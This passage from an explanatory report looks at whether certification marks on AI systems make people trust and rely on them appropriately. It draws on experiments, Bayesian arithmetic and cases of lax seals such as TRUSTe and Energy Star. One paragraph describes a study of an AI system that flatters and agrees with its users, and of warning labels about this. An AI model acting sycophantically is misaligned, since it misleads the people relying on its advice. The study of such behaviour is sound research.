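Conjoint studies also show people the alternatives, which may make them more discerning than usual. In Blösser and Weihrauch's pilot study, each of 302 participants rated every type of certifier, and the differences were larger than in the main study, where each person rated only one. The pilot also named example organisations, such as the auditing firm KPMG, so the larger differences may not be due only to seeing the alternatives. In practice, a job applicant normally sees one badge, with no other badge beside it to remind her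 that a stricter certifier could have done the assessment.

People seem to notice a certificate's scope when a study makes it visible. Kahdan and colleagues found that for high-risk uses, people trusted certificates for the AI application itself more than certificates for its development process or the company's management system, while for low-risk uses, certificates for the management system worked best. The British focus groups preferred "a certified product" to a product from "a certified AI company", partly because they wrongly assumed that a certified company would do its own checks. People could make the same mistake about a vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which does come from an outside auditor.

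### What experts and lay users look for

Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues (2026) interviewed the 15 AI experts and 15 lay users whose views on rechecking were discussed earlier. According to OwnYourAI's summary, lay users treated certification as a clear sign that they could trust a system, while the experts' trust depended on how robust the certification process was. Both groups preferred independent organisations as certifiers and also thought well of government agencies. Only one lay user supported private companies as certifiers, and the experts worried about the companies' conflicts of interest.

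The disagreement about rechecking follows from this difference. If a certificate is mainly a sign that a good organisation stands behind the system, a yearly renewal shows that it still does. But if the certificate is evidence about how a particular version behaves, it loses much of its value when the vendor changes the model. A tool updated monthly would go through twelve versions between yearly checks, so the experts' preference for checking every update makes sense for such a tool, although twelve assessments a year would cost far more than one.

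The two groups also wanted different protection against forged marks, which exploit users' trust in a certifier that never assessed the system. Experts proposed technical safeguards, such as cryptographic labels that software could verify, while lay users mostly wanted strict laws and penalties. The interviews included 30 people, so they are better evidence of what these views are than of how common they are.

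### A respected name on a narrow certificate

A narrow certification can mislead people more when it comes from a respected certifier than from an unknown one. Suppose a famous regulator and an unknown laboratory carry out the same data-protection audit equally well. In the earlier example, a data-protection mark justified raising the estimated chance that a screening tool is accurate from 50% to 60%, and the same increase is justified here whichever body issued the mark. If the recruiter raises his estimate to 62% after seeing the laboratory's mark but to 85% after seeing the regulator's, he overestimates by 2 percentage points in the first case and 25 in the second.

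Thinks Insight & Strategy recommend that communication about AI assurance focus on "the 'who' rather than the 'what'". This matches what people in the focus groups asked for, and it would probably raise trust. But it would also encourage the recruiter's second error, because people can't tell from a certifier's name what the certifier examined.

Blösser and Weihrauch report that in 2020 the auditing firm ORCAA gave a certification to HireVue, which sells hiring software. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book criticising harmful algorithms. A job applicant who had read it might reasonably expect her firm to be tough on vendors. But the applicant couldn't learn from ORCAA's name alone which parts of the software it had assessed, or for what.

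A good argument on the other side is that a respected certifier has more to lose if it is caught being lenient. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls cues that are costly to fake "expensive", and a certifier's reputation can make its mark expensive. Suppose a vendor offers €20,000 extra for a lenient audit, with a 5% chance that the public finds out. A certifier with €5 million of future business at stake would face an expected loss of €250,000 and should refuse. One with only €100,000 at stake would expect to lose €5,000 and might accept. In that case, users would be right to trust the better-known certifier more.

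How well this works depends on the chance of exposure, which may be very low for a screening tool because recruiters rarely learn when it wrongly rejects someone. If the chance were 0.1%, even the respected certifier's expected loss would be only €5,000, less than the vendor's offer. A government agency has no customers in the ordinary sense, but after a scandal it could lose public support or its officials could lose their jobs.

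Reputation also gives a certifier a reason to work carefully, but mainly on what it has agreed to assess. If a tool with a data-protection mark turns out to rank people badly, the certifier can truthfully say that it never tested the ranking. Whether it escapes blame depends on whether the public accepts that answer. Stewart and Zhang suggest that an unknown website's link to a trusted one might also lower trust in the trusted one, though their pretest did not examine this. If people blame certifiers for faults outside a mark's scope, a certifier with a good name has a strong reason to state that scope where users will see it.

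## Whether a mark changes how far people rely on AI advice

A recruiter may trust a certified screening tool more than an uncertified one and still accept the same recommendations from both. Two recent experiments measured how people used certified AI systems as well as how they rated them. In one, people followed more of a system's correct advice when the system was certified. In the other, certification did not significantly change how much money people entrusted to an AI adviser. It is still unclear whether marks affect people's ability to reject wrong advice. Experiments with accuracy figures suggest that such claims influence people less once they have seen how well a system performs, but in many jobs people never learn this.

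### Certified systems that make mistakes

The most direct test is *Certified But Imperfect*, an experiment that Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer published in April 2026. According to an online summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, 644 people used an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. The system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable. Participants rated the system before and after using it.

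Before use, average trust was 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones. Vigilance, a user's readiness to check the system's output, was 3.67 for certified systems and 3.87 for uncertified ones. A laboratory assistant who becomes less inclined to check samples herself is less likely to catch the system's mistakes.

OwnYourAI doesn't report how many points the trust scale had or how much the ratings varied. If the scale had five points, trust rose by 8.5% of its range, about the same as in the Swiss survey. The gain is still notable because a 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues had found no general effect of seals on trust.

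After people had used the system, certification no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. The system's reliability predicted both far better. People who had worked with an unreliable system trusted it less whether or not it was certified, so they evidently noticed many of its mistakes.

Certification still had an indirect effect through expectation violation, which occurs when a system does worse or better than the user expected. Suppose a recruiter expects an unmarked tool to be right 75% of the time and a marked one 90%, but both are right 65% of the time. The unmarked tool falls short by 10 percentage points and the marked one by 25. In the experiment, unreliable systems disappointed people more if they were certified, and this disappointment was associated with lower trust. RC Trust (2026), the research centre that announced the study, attributes this to certifications raising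 expectations beyond what they can guarantee.

The evidence is weakest for the last step in this chain because the researchers could randomly assign certification and reliability but not disappointment. Someone who came to distrust the system for another reason may also have reported that it fell short of expectations.

Even if the effect is real, it is not necessarily harmful. An unreliable system deserves little trust, and a user disappointed by it may judge it more accurately than one who never expected much. The effect becomes harmful if trust falls so far that the user also ignores the system's good advice. OwnYourAI does not report the average ratings after use, which would help distinguish these cases.

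### Following more correct advice

Certification also raised relative AI reliance, which measures how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice. The improvement was clearest with unreliable systems. OwnYourAI concludes that certifications "improve appropriate reliance".

That conclusion goes too far, because someone who accepted every piece of advice without reading it would get a perfect score. The score would rise whether certification helped people recognise good advice or just made them readier to agree. Distinguishing the two also requires relative self-reliance, which measures how well people resist wrong advice, but OwnYourAI reports no result for it. The drop in vigilance before use makes a general readiness to agree at least plausible.

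The missing figure matters most for the unreliable systems, where the reported benefit was largest, since these also gave the most wrong advice.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to separate the two explanations. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less plausible to the user, who follows it if its plausibility is above some threshold. The user's ability to tell right advice from wrong is then

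d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero.

As an invented example, suppose a mark raises the share of right advice that a recruiter follows from 70% to 85%, and the share of wrong advice from 30% to 50%. Without the mark, d′ is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05. With it, d′ is 1.04 − 0, or 1.04. The recruiter has lowered his threshold for agreeing, so he follows more of both kinds of advice, but he is no better at telling right advice from wrong.

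### When readier agreement pays off

A user who merely agrees more often can still make better decisions if the system is accurate enough. Let p be the share of the tool's advice that is right. In a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether an applicant meets a job's requirements, a recruiter decides correctly by following right advice or by rejecting wrong advice. A mark therefore increases the number of correct decisions only if

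p × (rise in following right advice) > (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice).

With the numbers above, people follow right advice 15 percentage points more often and wrong advice 20 points more often. If p is the share of advice that is right, the extra right advice followed equals the extra wrong advice followed when 0.15p = 0.20(1 − p), which gives p = 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 57%.

| Accuracy of the tool | Correct decisions per 100, no mark | Correct decisions per 100, mark |
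|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 67.5 |
| 57% | 70 | 70 |
| 80% | 70 | 78 |
| 95% | 70 | 83 |

At 80% accuracy, the mark increases both decision quality and overreliance: the recruiter makes eight more correct decisions per 100, but accepts half of the tool's wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Schöffer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that researchers should distinguish reliance from decision quality. Here, they would reach opposite conclusions about the mark depending on which they measured. The recruiter would do slightly better by following the tool every time, which would give 80 correct decisions per 100.

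The break-even point depends on the task. A laboratory assistant who has to identify one of many bacteria may reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. If she finds the right answer half the time after rejecting wrong advice, she loses only half as many correct answers by accepting such advice, and the break-even accuracy falls to 40%.

The mark can do more harm than good when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose acting on a wrong verdict does five times as much harm as ignoring a right one. With an 80% accurate tool, the mark leads the user to follow 12 more right verdicts and 4 more wrong ones per 100 verdicts. The extra harm is 4 × 5 = 20, compared with a benefit of 12. The mark would do more good than harm only if the tool were right more than 87% of the time.

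Whether the mark helps also depends on which cases people use the tool for. A tool may be right about 85% of all applicants but only 55% of the difficult ones. If a recruiter decides the easy cases himself and consults the tool only on the rest, the mark makes his decisions worse, even though the tool's overall accuracy is far above the break-even point. None of the main certification schemes shows users an accuracy figure, so he can't easily find out whether the tool's accuracy on the cases he gives it is above that point.

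### Money entrusted to a certified adviser

Tausch and colleagues measured behaviour in a different way. The people who rated their imaginary investment adviser also imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it the adviser should invest. The rest would go into an account that lost value through inflation. (The paper's abstract gives the inheritance as €10,000. This is a slip, since the full text describes a choice between €0 and €100,000 and the abstract itself reports a median investment of €65,000.)

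| | AI with no assurance | Certified AI | Formally verified AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |
| Most common investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €80,000 |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |

The data do not show that verification affects how much people invest. The question in the paper's title is whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and its discussion presents the higher sums as a sign that verification matters, but the differences between the averages were not significant (p = 0.538). A second test, which compared the ranks of the investments and so was less sensitive to extreme values, also found no significant difference (p = 0.417). Given how widely investments varied in the sample, the true effect of verification could plausibly be anywhere from about €3,000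 less to €12,000 more, and that of certification from about €5,000 less to €10,000 more.

The difference between the medians is more striking, at €15,000, but many participants chose round sums such as €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000. When answers cluster like this, the median can move a long way if a few people choose differently.

Still, the measure did detect a difference between human and AI advisers. People gave a certified human adviser €59,696 on average, significantly more than they gave the three AI advisers combined, although the difference was small and the test was one-sided.

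The certificate's wording may help explain why it had so little effect. The certifier in the story was the AI laboratory of TÜV, a German inspection organisation famous for checking cars, so most of the German participants would have known the name. But the description added that certifying the adviser, FinBot, "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Participants who took this seriously had no reason to expect better investments from the certified version, and they would have been right not to trust it more, because the certificate covered only standards and processes.

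This can't be the whole explanation, because participants with the verified adviser read that it was formally guaranteed to function correctly, and they did not trust it more either. Tausch and colleagues suggest that people may not have noticed the information or may have thought it unimportant. Participants also had no real money at stake, so they had little reason to study a certificate.

They also raise the possibility that seals influence behaviour unconsciously, without changing the trust people report. That would be an important finding, since most research on marks relies on questionnaires. But it would require a dependable difference in behaviour, which this experiment did not find. The experiment also couldn't have measured overreliance, because there was no correct sum to invest.

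#### How much behaviour can follow from trust

People who trusted their adviser more did give it more money, with a correlation of 0.46 between trust and investment. In the Swiss survey, the label raised trust by up to 0.3 standard deviations. If trust affects behaviour as strongly as this correlation suggests, a mark could increase reliance through trust by up to roughly 0.3 × 0.46, or 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting such a small change, but Tausch and colleagues had about 130.

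The same arithmetic may explain a result from a much larger study of warning labels, which have the opposite purpose. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people interacted with an AI system that tended to flatter them and agree with them. Some saw no label, while others saw a notice that they were interacting with AI, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning about sycophancy and its impact.

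The plain notice made no significant difference. Both warnings lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18, and people said they were less likely to use it again. The warnings had only a limited effect on how far the system's advice swayed them. But given the correlation of 0.46 between trust and reliance, such small drops in trust would lower reliance by only 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, an effect that could easily go undetected even in this study. Labels may therefore change behaviour as well as attitudes.

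### How experience displaces an earlier claim

The effect of certification faded in the bacteria experiment, and earlier research found something similar with accuracy figures. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people in the United States to predict the outcome of 40 speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, predicted whether one of them would want to see the other again, saw an AI model's prediction and could then change their own.

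Some participants read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others saw no figure. The model's predictions were identical in every group, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the figure. After 20 dates, everyone learned their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before this feedback, people followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60% or 70% or not given. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, and 1.4% after the feedback. Its share of the variation in trust ratings fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. Paying some participants 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

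Seeing how often the model was right greatly weakened the effect of its stated accuracy but did not eliminate it. In a second experiment with 757 people, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. Among people who saw a perfect record, a stated accuracy of 90% still led to more agreement with the model than one of 60%. Among those who saw 55%, the difference was no longer significant. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and this wider gap still affected agreement even after people saw the model score 55%.

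The effect of a certification mark might fade more slowly than that of a stated accuracy figure, because no particular score contradicts the words "trustworthy AI" the way seeing 55% contradicts a claim of 90%. But people may give such a vague claim little weight to begin with. The bacteria experiment found no direct effect on trust after use, which fits the pattern for accuracy figures, but nobody seems to have compared marks and figures in one experiment.

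Yin and colleagues also found that individual users tended to trust the model more after learning that it had done better than they had. But if the model had done much worse than its stated accuracy, learning that it had outperformed them did not increase their trust, apparently because the model had violated their expectations. An inflated claim can thus make people undervalue a system that would improve their decisions.

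#### Why a correct figure may not be enough

If people misjudge AI systems because they don't understand percentages, a better explanation should help. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a test of this idea in which 281 people decided whether to approve loans. One group saw only the system's advice, and a second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group saw the advice, the percentage and a comparison, for example that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

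The comparisons did not help people rely on the AI more appropriately, even those who were less comfortable with numbers. A second study with 248 people, each of whom saw several comparisons, confirmed this. The comparisons slightly improved some ratings of trust but not people's decisions. A speaker at the Origen workshop concluded from this research and the speed-dating experiments that a performance figure can change how much people rely on a system overall, but doesn't help them tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

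He and colleagues think the participants overestimated their own ability. In a pilot study, 20 people who judged the ten loans without advice got only 43% right. The system was right on six of the ten, so copying it would have scored 60%. A certification mark that made the participants more willing to agree with the system might well have improved their results. But if He and colleagues are right, participants didn't agree more often because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and a mark on the system doesn't correct that.

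### When errors come and how serious they are

People's own experience with a tool can also mislead them. Suppose a marked tool is right 90% of the time and each person uses it ten times. About 35% of them will see no errors (0.9¹⁰), while about 26% will see two or more. The first group may conclude that the tool fully deserved its mark, and the second may feel deceived by it.

People who see an AI system make the same number of errors can still reach different conclusions. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch an AI system classify 14 images. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. The system made at most one mistake, which was always to flag a harmless image as dangerous. The mistake came first,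 last or at a random point, and was either mild or serious.

In every group that saw an error, the system was right 13 times out of 14. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.27 in the groups assigned to mild errors and 3.03 in those assigned to serious ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant remarked, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

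A serious error should count for more than a mild one, but it is harder to justify giving an error extra weight because it came last. Differences between particular groups were significant only in the military setting, and the evidence that timing and severity interact weakened (p = 0.08) when Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors.

Early errors can also reduce reliance. In the 2024 study *To Err Is AI!*, He and colleagues had people examine an AI system's performance before working with it, hoping they would learn when to trust it. Those who saw its weaknesses early underestimated the system and relied on it less. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the military result. Freel and colleagues asked for a trust rating at the end, when the last image was fresh in people's minds, while an early bad impression can influence every later decision.

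It is also hard to tell from a single rating at the end whether people's trust was well placed. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) object that researchers often judge calibration from overall trust ratings without comparing them with evidence of performance. A rating of 2.72 might be too low for a system that is right 93% of the time, or appropriate if one of its mistakes could kill someone.

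For a vendor, the benefit of a mark therefore depends partly on luck. The mark raises all customers' expectations, but some will encounter a serious error in their first week and others not for a year.

### Where users rarely learn that advice was wrong

Experience can outweigh a mark only if users find out how the system has performed, as they did in these experiments. Yin and colleagues showed participants the model's score on a screen, Tausch and colleagues told theirs whether the investment had made money, and anyone could see that the images Freel and colleagues used were harmless. People seldom get feedback that clear or quick at work.

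The recruiter also gets feedback only on the applicants who are hired. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, a company that hired everyone the tool accepted would discover the 20 unqualified hires but not the 60 qualified people it had turned away, so three-quarters of the tool's 80 mistakes would stay hidden. The company might respond to the mistakes it sees by making the tool stricter, which would turn away even more qualified people.

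He, Buijsman and Gadiraju cite research by Lu and Yin, which found that when people get little feedback, both their trust in a model and their reliance on it depend on how often it agrees with them on decisions they feel confident about. Agreement is a very weak guide to accuracy, though it is reasonable to consider. Suppose the recruiter is right about 70% of applicants, and his mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If the tool is right 80% of the time, the two agree on 62% of applicants (56% where both are right and 6% where both are wrong). If the tool is right 60% of the time, they agree on 54%. The tool's accuracy is 20 percentage points lower, but agreement drops by only 8 points, or fewer than two applicants in every 20, which he would hardly notice.

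Agreement is even less informative if the vendor trained the tool on the company's past decisions. The tool may then have learned the recruiter's prejudices, so the two make the same mistakes. He could take the tool's near-constant agreement and its mark as two independent reasons to trust it.

In such a job, a mark could influence people for much longer than it did in the experiments. If the recruiter learns the outcome of one verdict in 20, he needs 400 verdicts to get as much feedback as the speed-dating participants got from their first 20. If the mark also makes him less vigilant, as certification did before use in the bacteria experiment, he will miss some of the errors he could have caught by reading the CVs. He would then see less of the evidence that might lead him to trust the mark less, though no experiment has yet followed users for long enough to test this.

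Students learning from AI-written material are in a similar position, since they can't easily spot errors in a subject they don't yet know. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reports on a university course in which such material carried an "expert-verified" label. Students relied on the label instead of systematically checking the material themselves. This was reasonable, because someone they knew from their tutorials had checked it.

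According to the study, the label could stay in place after checking had become cursory, for instance because the university was producing more material than its staff had time to read, or because a model update had changed what the errors looked like. Generating another hundred pages takes almost no effort, but checking them takes as long as before. A student who learned a wrong formula from a labelled page might not discover the error until the exam, and might still not discover it then if the same expert had written the exam in a hurry from the same material.

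## Whether marked products are safer than unmarked ones

A job applicant may be right to trust a screening tool more because it has a safety mark. Her trust is excessive only if it goes beyond what the mark predicts about the tool, which depends on which vendors obtain the mark. If careful vendors obtain it more often than careless ones, marked tools are better on average, even if the certifier never tested how they rank people. If careless vendors obtain it more often, she should trust a marked tool less than an unmarked one. Older marks include examples of both. In the 2000s, websites with the best-known privacy seal were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites, while cars with good ratings in an independent crash test do protect their drivers better.

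### How much trust a mark justifies

Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose that 80% of the vendors of screening tools are sound, meaning that their tools work about as well as they claim. Suppose also that 60% of the sound vendors and 30% of the unsound ones hold a mark. The probability that a marked vendor is sound is then

P(sound | mark) = P(mark | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(mark | sound) × P(sound) + P(mark | unsound) × P(unsound)]

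= (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.48 ÷ 0.54, or about 89%.

Out of 1,000 vendors, 480 of the 800 sound ones (60%) and 60 of the 200 unsound ones (30%) hold the mark. If the two rates are swapped, 240 sound vendors and 120 unsound ones hold it, so only 67% of marked vendors are sound, compared with 80% of all vendors. A recruiter who knew this should become more suspicious of a vendor on seeing the mark.

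| Sound vendors with the mark | Unsound vendors with the mark | Marked vendors that are sound | Unmarked vendors that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 89% | 70% |
| 45% | 45% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% | 88% |

In the top row, a recruiter who raises his estimate from 80% to 89% becomes better calibrated. One who raises it to 95% trusts the vendor too much, even though the mark is informative. In the bottom row, any increase makes his estimate less accurate.

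How much a mark raises the odds that its holder is sound depends only on how many times more often sound vendors hold it than unsound ones. Sound vendors outnumber unsound ones 4 to 1 overall, so if they are twice as likely to hold a mark, they outnumber unsound ones 8 to 1 among its holders. The result is the same if only 6% of sound vendors and 3% of unsound ones hold the mark. A rare mark is therefore not necessarily strict, since it may be rare only because few vendors have applied.

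Nobody knows these rates for the labels used in the experiments on stated trust. Researchers have to measure the quality of marked and unmarked products to learn whether a mark deserves trust.

### Why worse vendors may want the mark more

When a certifier checks so little that good and bad vendors pay the same for its mark, the vendors with the most to gain will apply. Suppose a mark costs every vendor €60,000. If it would add €30,000 in sales for a well-known vendor that customers already trust and €100,000 for one they suspect, only the second will buy it. If customers' suspicions are even partly right, the mark will attract worse vendors, which is called adverse selection. In the website experiments on the trust tipping point, seals helped only the sites that looked least trustworthy without one, which suggests that this difference in gains is realistic.

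Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) reports that sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known online certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The conference version, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), presents the data, which cover about half a million of the most visited websites.

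Edelman judged which sites deserved trust using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages it received. It also installed each site's downloadable programs on a virtual computer and scanned them for spyware. These tests revealed information that ordinary visitors, and apparently the certifiers, did not have. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

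| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

About 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy ones. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have slightly lowered their estimate of the chance that the site was trustworthy, from 97.5% to 94.6%. Nearly all the sites with the seal were trustworthy, but a shopper who chose sites because of it would have encountered about twice as many untrustworthy ones as a shopper who ignored it.

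Testers gave an email address to MaxMoolah, one of the bad sites, and it then received 485 emails a week from many different senders. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies. Another certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known for installing itself without users' consent and reinstalling itself after they removed it.

#### Whether the comparison is fair

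Certified sites tended to be more complex, and a site with downloads and sign-up forms can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a static page can. When Edelman compared only sites with such features, the TRUSTe sites still did significantly worse, but the gap was smaller. The regression coefficients imply that roughly 7% of the certified complex sites were untrustworthy, against 5% of the uncertified ones. The ratio falls from about 2.2 to about 1.5, so part of the original difference probably came from the complexity of the sites that seek a seal rather than from their honesty.

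TRUSTe replied on its blog that SiteAdvisor was a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It added that Direct Revenue and MaxMoolah were no longer in its programme, and that a third company Edelman had named appeared on its customer list because of a database error. The objection about SiteAdvisor's scope is partly right. TRUSTe's rules required a site to disclose how it used personal data but did not limit how many emails it could send, so a site could send excessive email to everyone who registered and still qualify for the seal.

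Edelman assumes that most people take such a seal as a general sign of good business practice, which fits the experiments on older marks, so that defence would satisfy only visitors who knew the rules. TRUSTe also had trouble with matters its seal did cover. In 2004 it investigated the company Gratis Internet after users complained, and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy promised not to. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

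#### How a seal gets worse

The TRUSTe seal seems to have been more reliable in its early years. Edelman took old membership lists from the Internet Archive and checked how many of the listed sites SiteAdvisor rated as untrustworthy at the time of his study. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures cover TRUSTe's whole membership, while the 5.4% above covers only members among the most visited sites.

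The method assumes that a site that was bad in 2006 had always been bad, and some sites must have changed. But the trend fits the seal's history. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe, partly to avoid government regulation, and more controversial businesses joined later.

If users quickly learned that a seal like this was unreliable, it would lose its value and vendors would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that it can survive because some users judge it by the sites that held it years ago, and others never learn. Slow learning seems even more likely with AI screening tools, because recruiters rarely discover the tools' mistakes. A certifier could therefore benefit for a long time from the reputation it earned through careful early decisions.

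#### The stricter seal

BBBOnLine, a seal from the Better Business Bureau (a US network of business associations), did better. Its privacy programme required applicants to belong to a local branch, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves.

Only 3 of the 287 sites with the BBBOnLine seal were untrustworthy. If they had been no better than other sites, one would expect about 7, and chance would produce 3 or fewer about 7% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the result also held among complex sites, but the coefficient printed there is negative, which would mean the sealed sites were worse. This may be a misprint, and it isn't significant either. His data are therefore only weak evidence that the strict seal was a good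 sign, though they are strong evidence that the lax one was a bad sign.

BBBOnLine closed its strict privacy seal programme to new applicants when it had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. The Better Business Bureau also had a separate reliability seal programme with some 50,000 members. It examined these members less closely, and they were somewhat less trustworthy than those in the privacy programme.

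### Missed re-checks

TRUSTe also failed to do some of the checking it had promised. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 yearly re-checks of companies with its seal between 2006 and January 2013. Visitors could not have noticed, since the seal looked the same whether TRUSTe had last reviewed the site a month earlier or two years earlier.

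TRUSTe responded that these cases were less than 10% of its scheduled reviews and that all of them involved clients with multi-year contracts. *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014) quotes TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, who explained that 90% of those clients had two-year contracts and so were reviewed every other year. If both sides' figures are right, TRUSTe had scheduled more than 10,000 reviews and carried out most of them. When it missed a review, the site's seal was based on older evidence than TRUSTe had told the public, though this doesn't mean that the site had broken any rule.

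TRUSTe paid $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). That is less than $200 for each review it missed, while a single client could pay TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year. The bad publicity may have cost TRUSTe more, but the payment alone would hardly deter a certifier from skipping reviews.

The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status. The corporate status provision concerns an allegation that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. Such a misrepresentation could easily have affected how much people trusted the seal, since participants in the British experiment on certifiers approved more of non-profit certifiers than of for-profit ones.

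AI marks depend on the same kind of promise, and a badge on a website doesn't show when the last audit took place. A missed audit would matter more for an AI system than for a privacy policy, because the vendor may have replaced the model since the previous audit.

### When the vendor pays the certifier

A certifier that earns a fee from each successful applicant loses money by being strict, because each refusal forfeits a fee and may discourage other vendors from applying. Edelman reports that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, so it faced little liability if it certified a bad site.

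Vendor fees can't fully explain TRUSTe's poor results, because BBBOnLine also charged its members, up to $7,000 a year. Edelman suggests that the Better Business Bureau's tradition of self-regulation and its local evaluators protected it from the temptation these fees create. Two seals are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

Much better evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a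 fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Even if every plant they reported was a real violator, 52 of every 93 plants they cleared, or 56%, were violators too. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

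Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. Honest auditing therefore made some dirty plants cleaner, as well as distinguishing them from clean ones. A strict mark for screening tools might also improve the tools if vendors repaired them to pass.

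The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't fully separate the effect of who pays from the effect of repeated measurements. The audits also went to a regulator that could punish a plant, while someone who sees a badge on an AI product can usually only choose a different product. Still, the old Gujarat system closely resembles how AI certification works today. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its auditor, and under the EU AI Act, the vendor of a biometric system can usually choose its notified body. Repeating measurements would be easier for software than for a factory chimney, because a second laboratory could run the same tool on a new set of applications without visiting a site.

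### Bogus products with a genuine mark

Energy Star is a US government label for appliances and other products that use little energy. In a covert test reported in 2010, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, invented four companies and submitted 20 fictitious products for the label. The programme approved 15, rejected two and did not respond about the other three. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock and a "room air cleaner" whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. The programme had mostly accepted manufacturers' energy figures without checking them.

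This result occurred because it was very easy to get the label by lying. The government, which people tend to prefer as a certifier, ran the label with no vendor involved, so conflicts of interest among private certifiers can't explain the result.

But the test measured only how often a fraudulent application succeeds, which was 75%. The harm also depends on how many companies apply fraudulently, so the test does not show that the Energy Star fridges in shops wasted energy. A year earlier, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency, which helped to run the programme, had tested 60 real products with the label, and all but one met the standard. Most manufacturers evidently told the truth, perhaps because a large company with a factory and a brand has a lot to lose if a competitor tests its fridge. A new software vendor may have much less to lose, so the same lax process could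 produce a much less reliable mark for AI tools.

A 98% pass rate among labelled fridges also doesn't prove that the label is informative. If 98% of unlabelled fridges would have passed too, the label wouldn't help buyers choose a fridge.

After the GAO's report, the programme began to require tests in accredited laboratories.

### A rating that predicts survival

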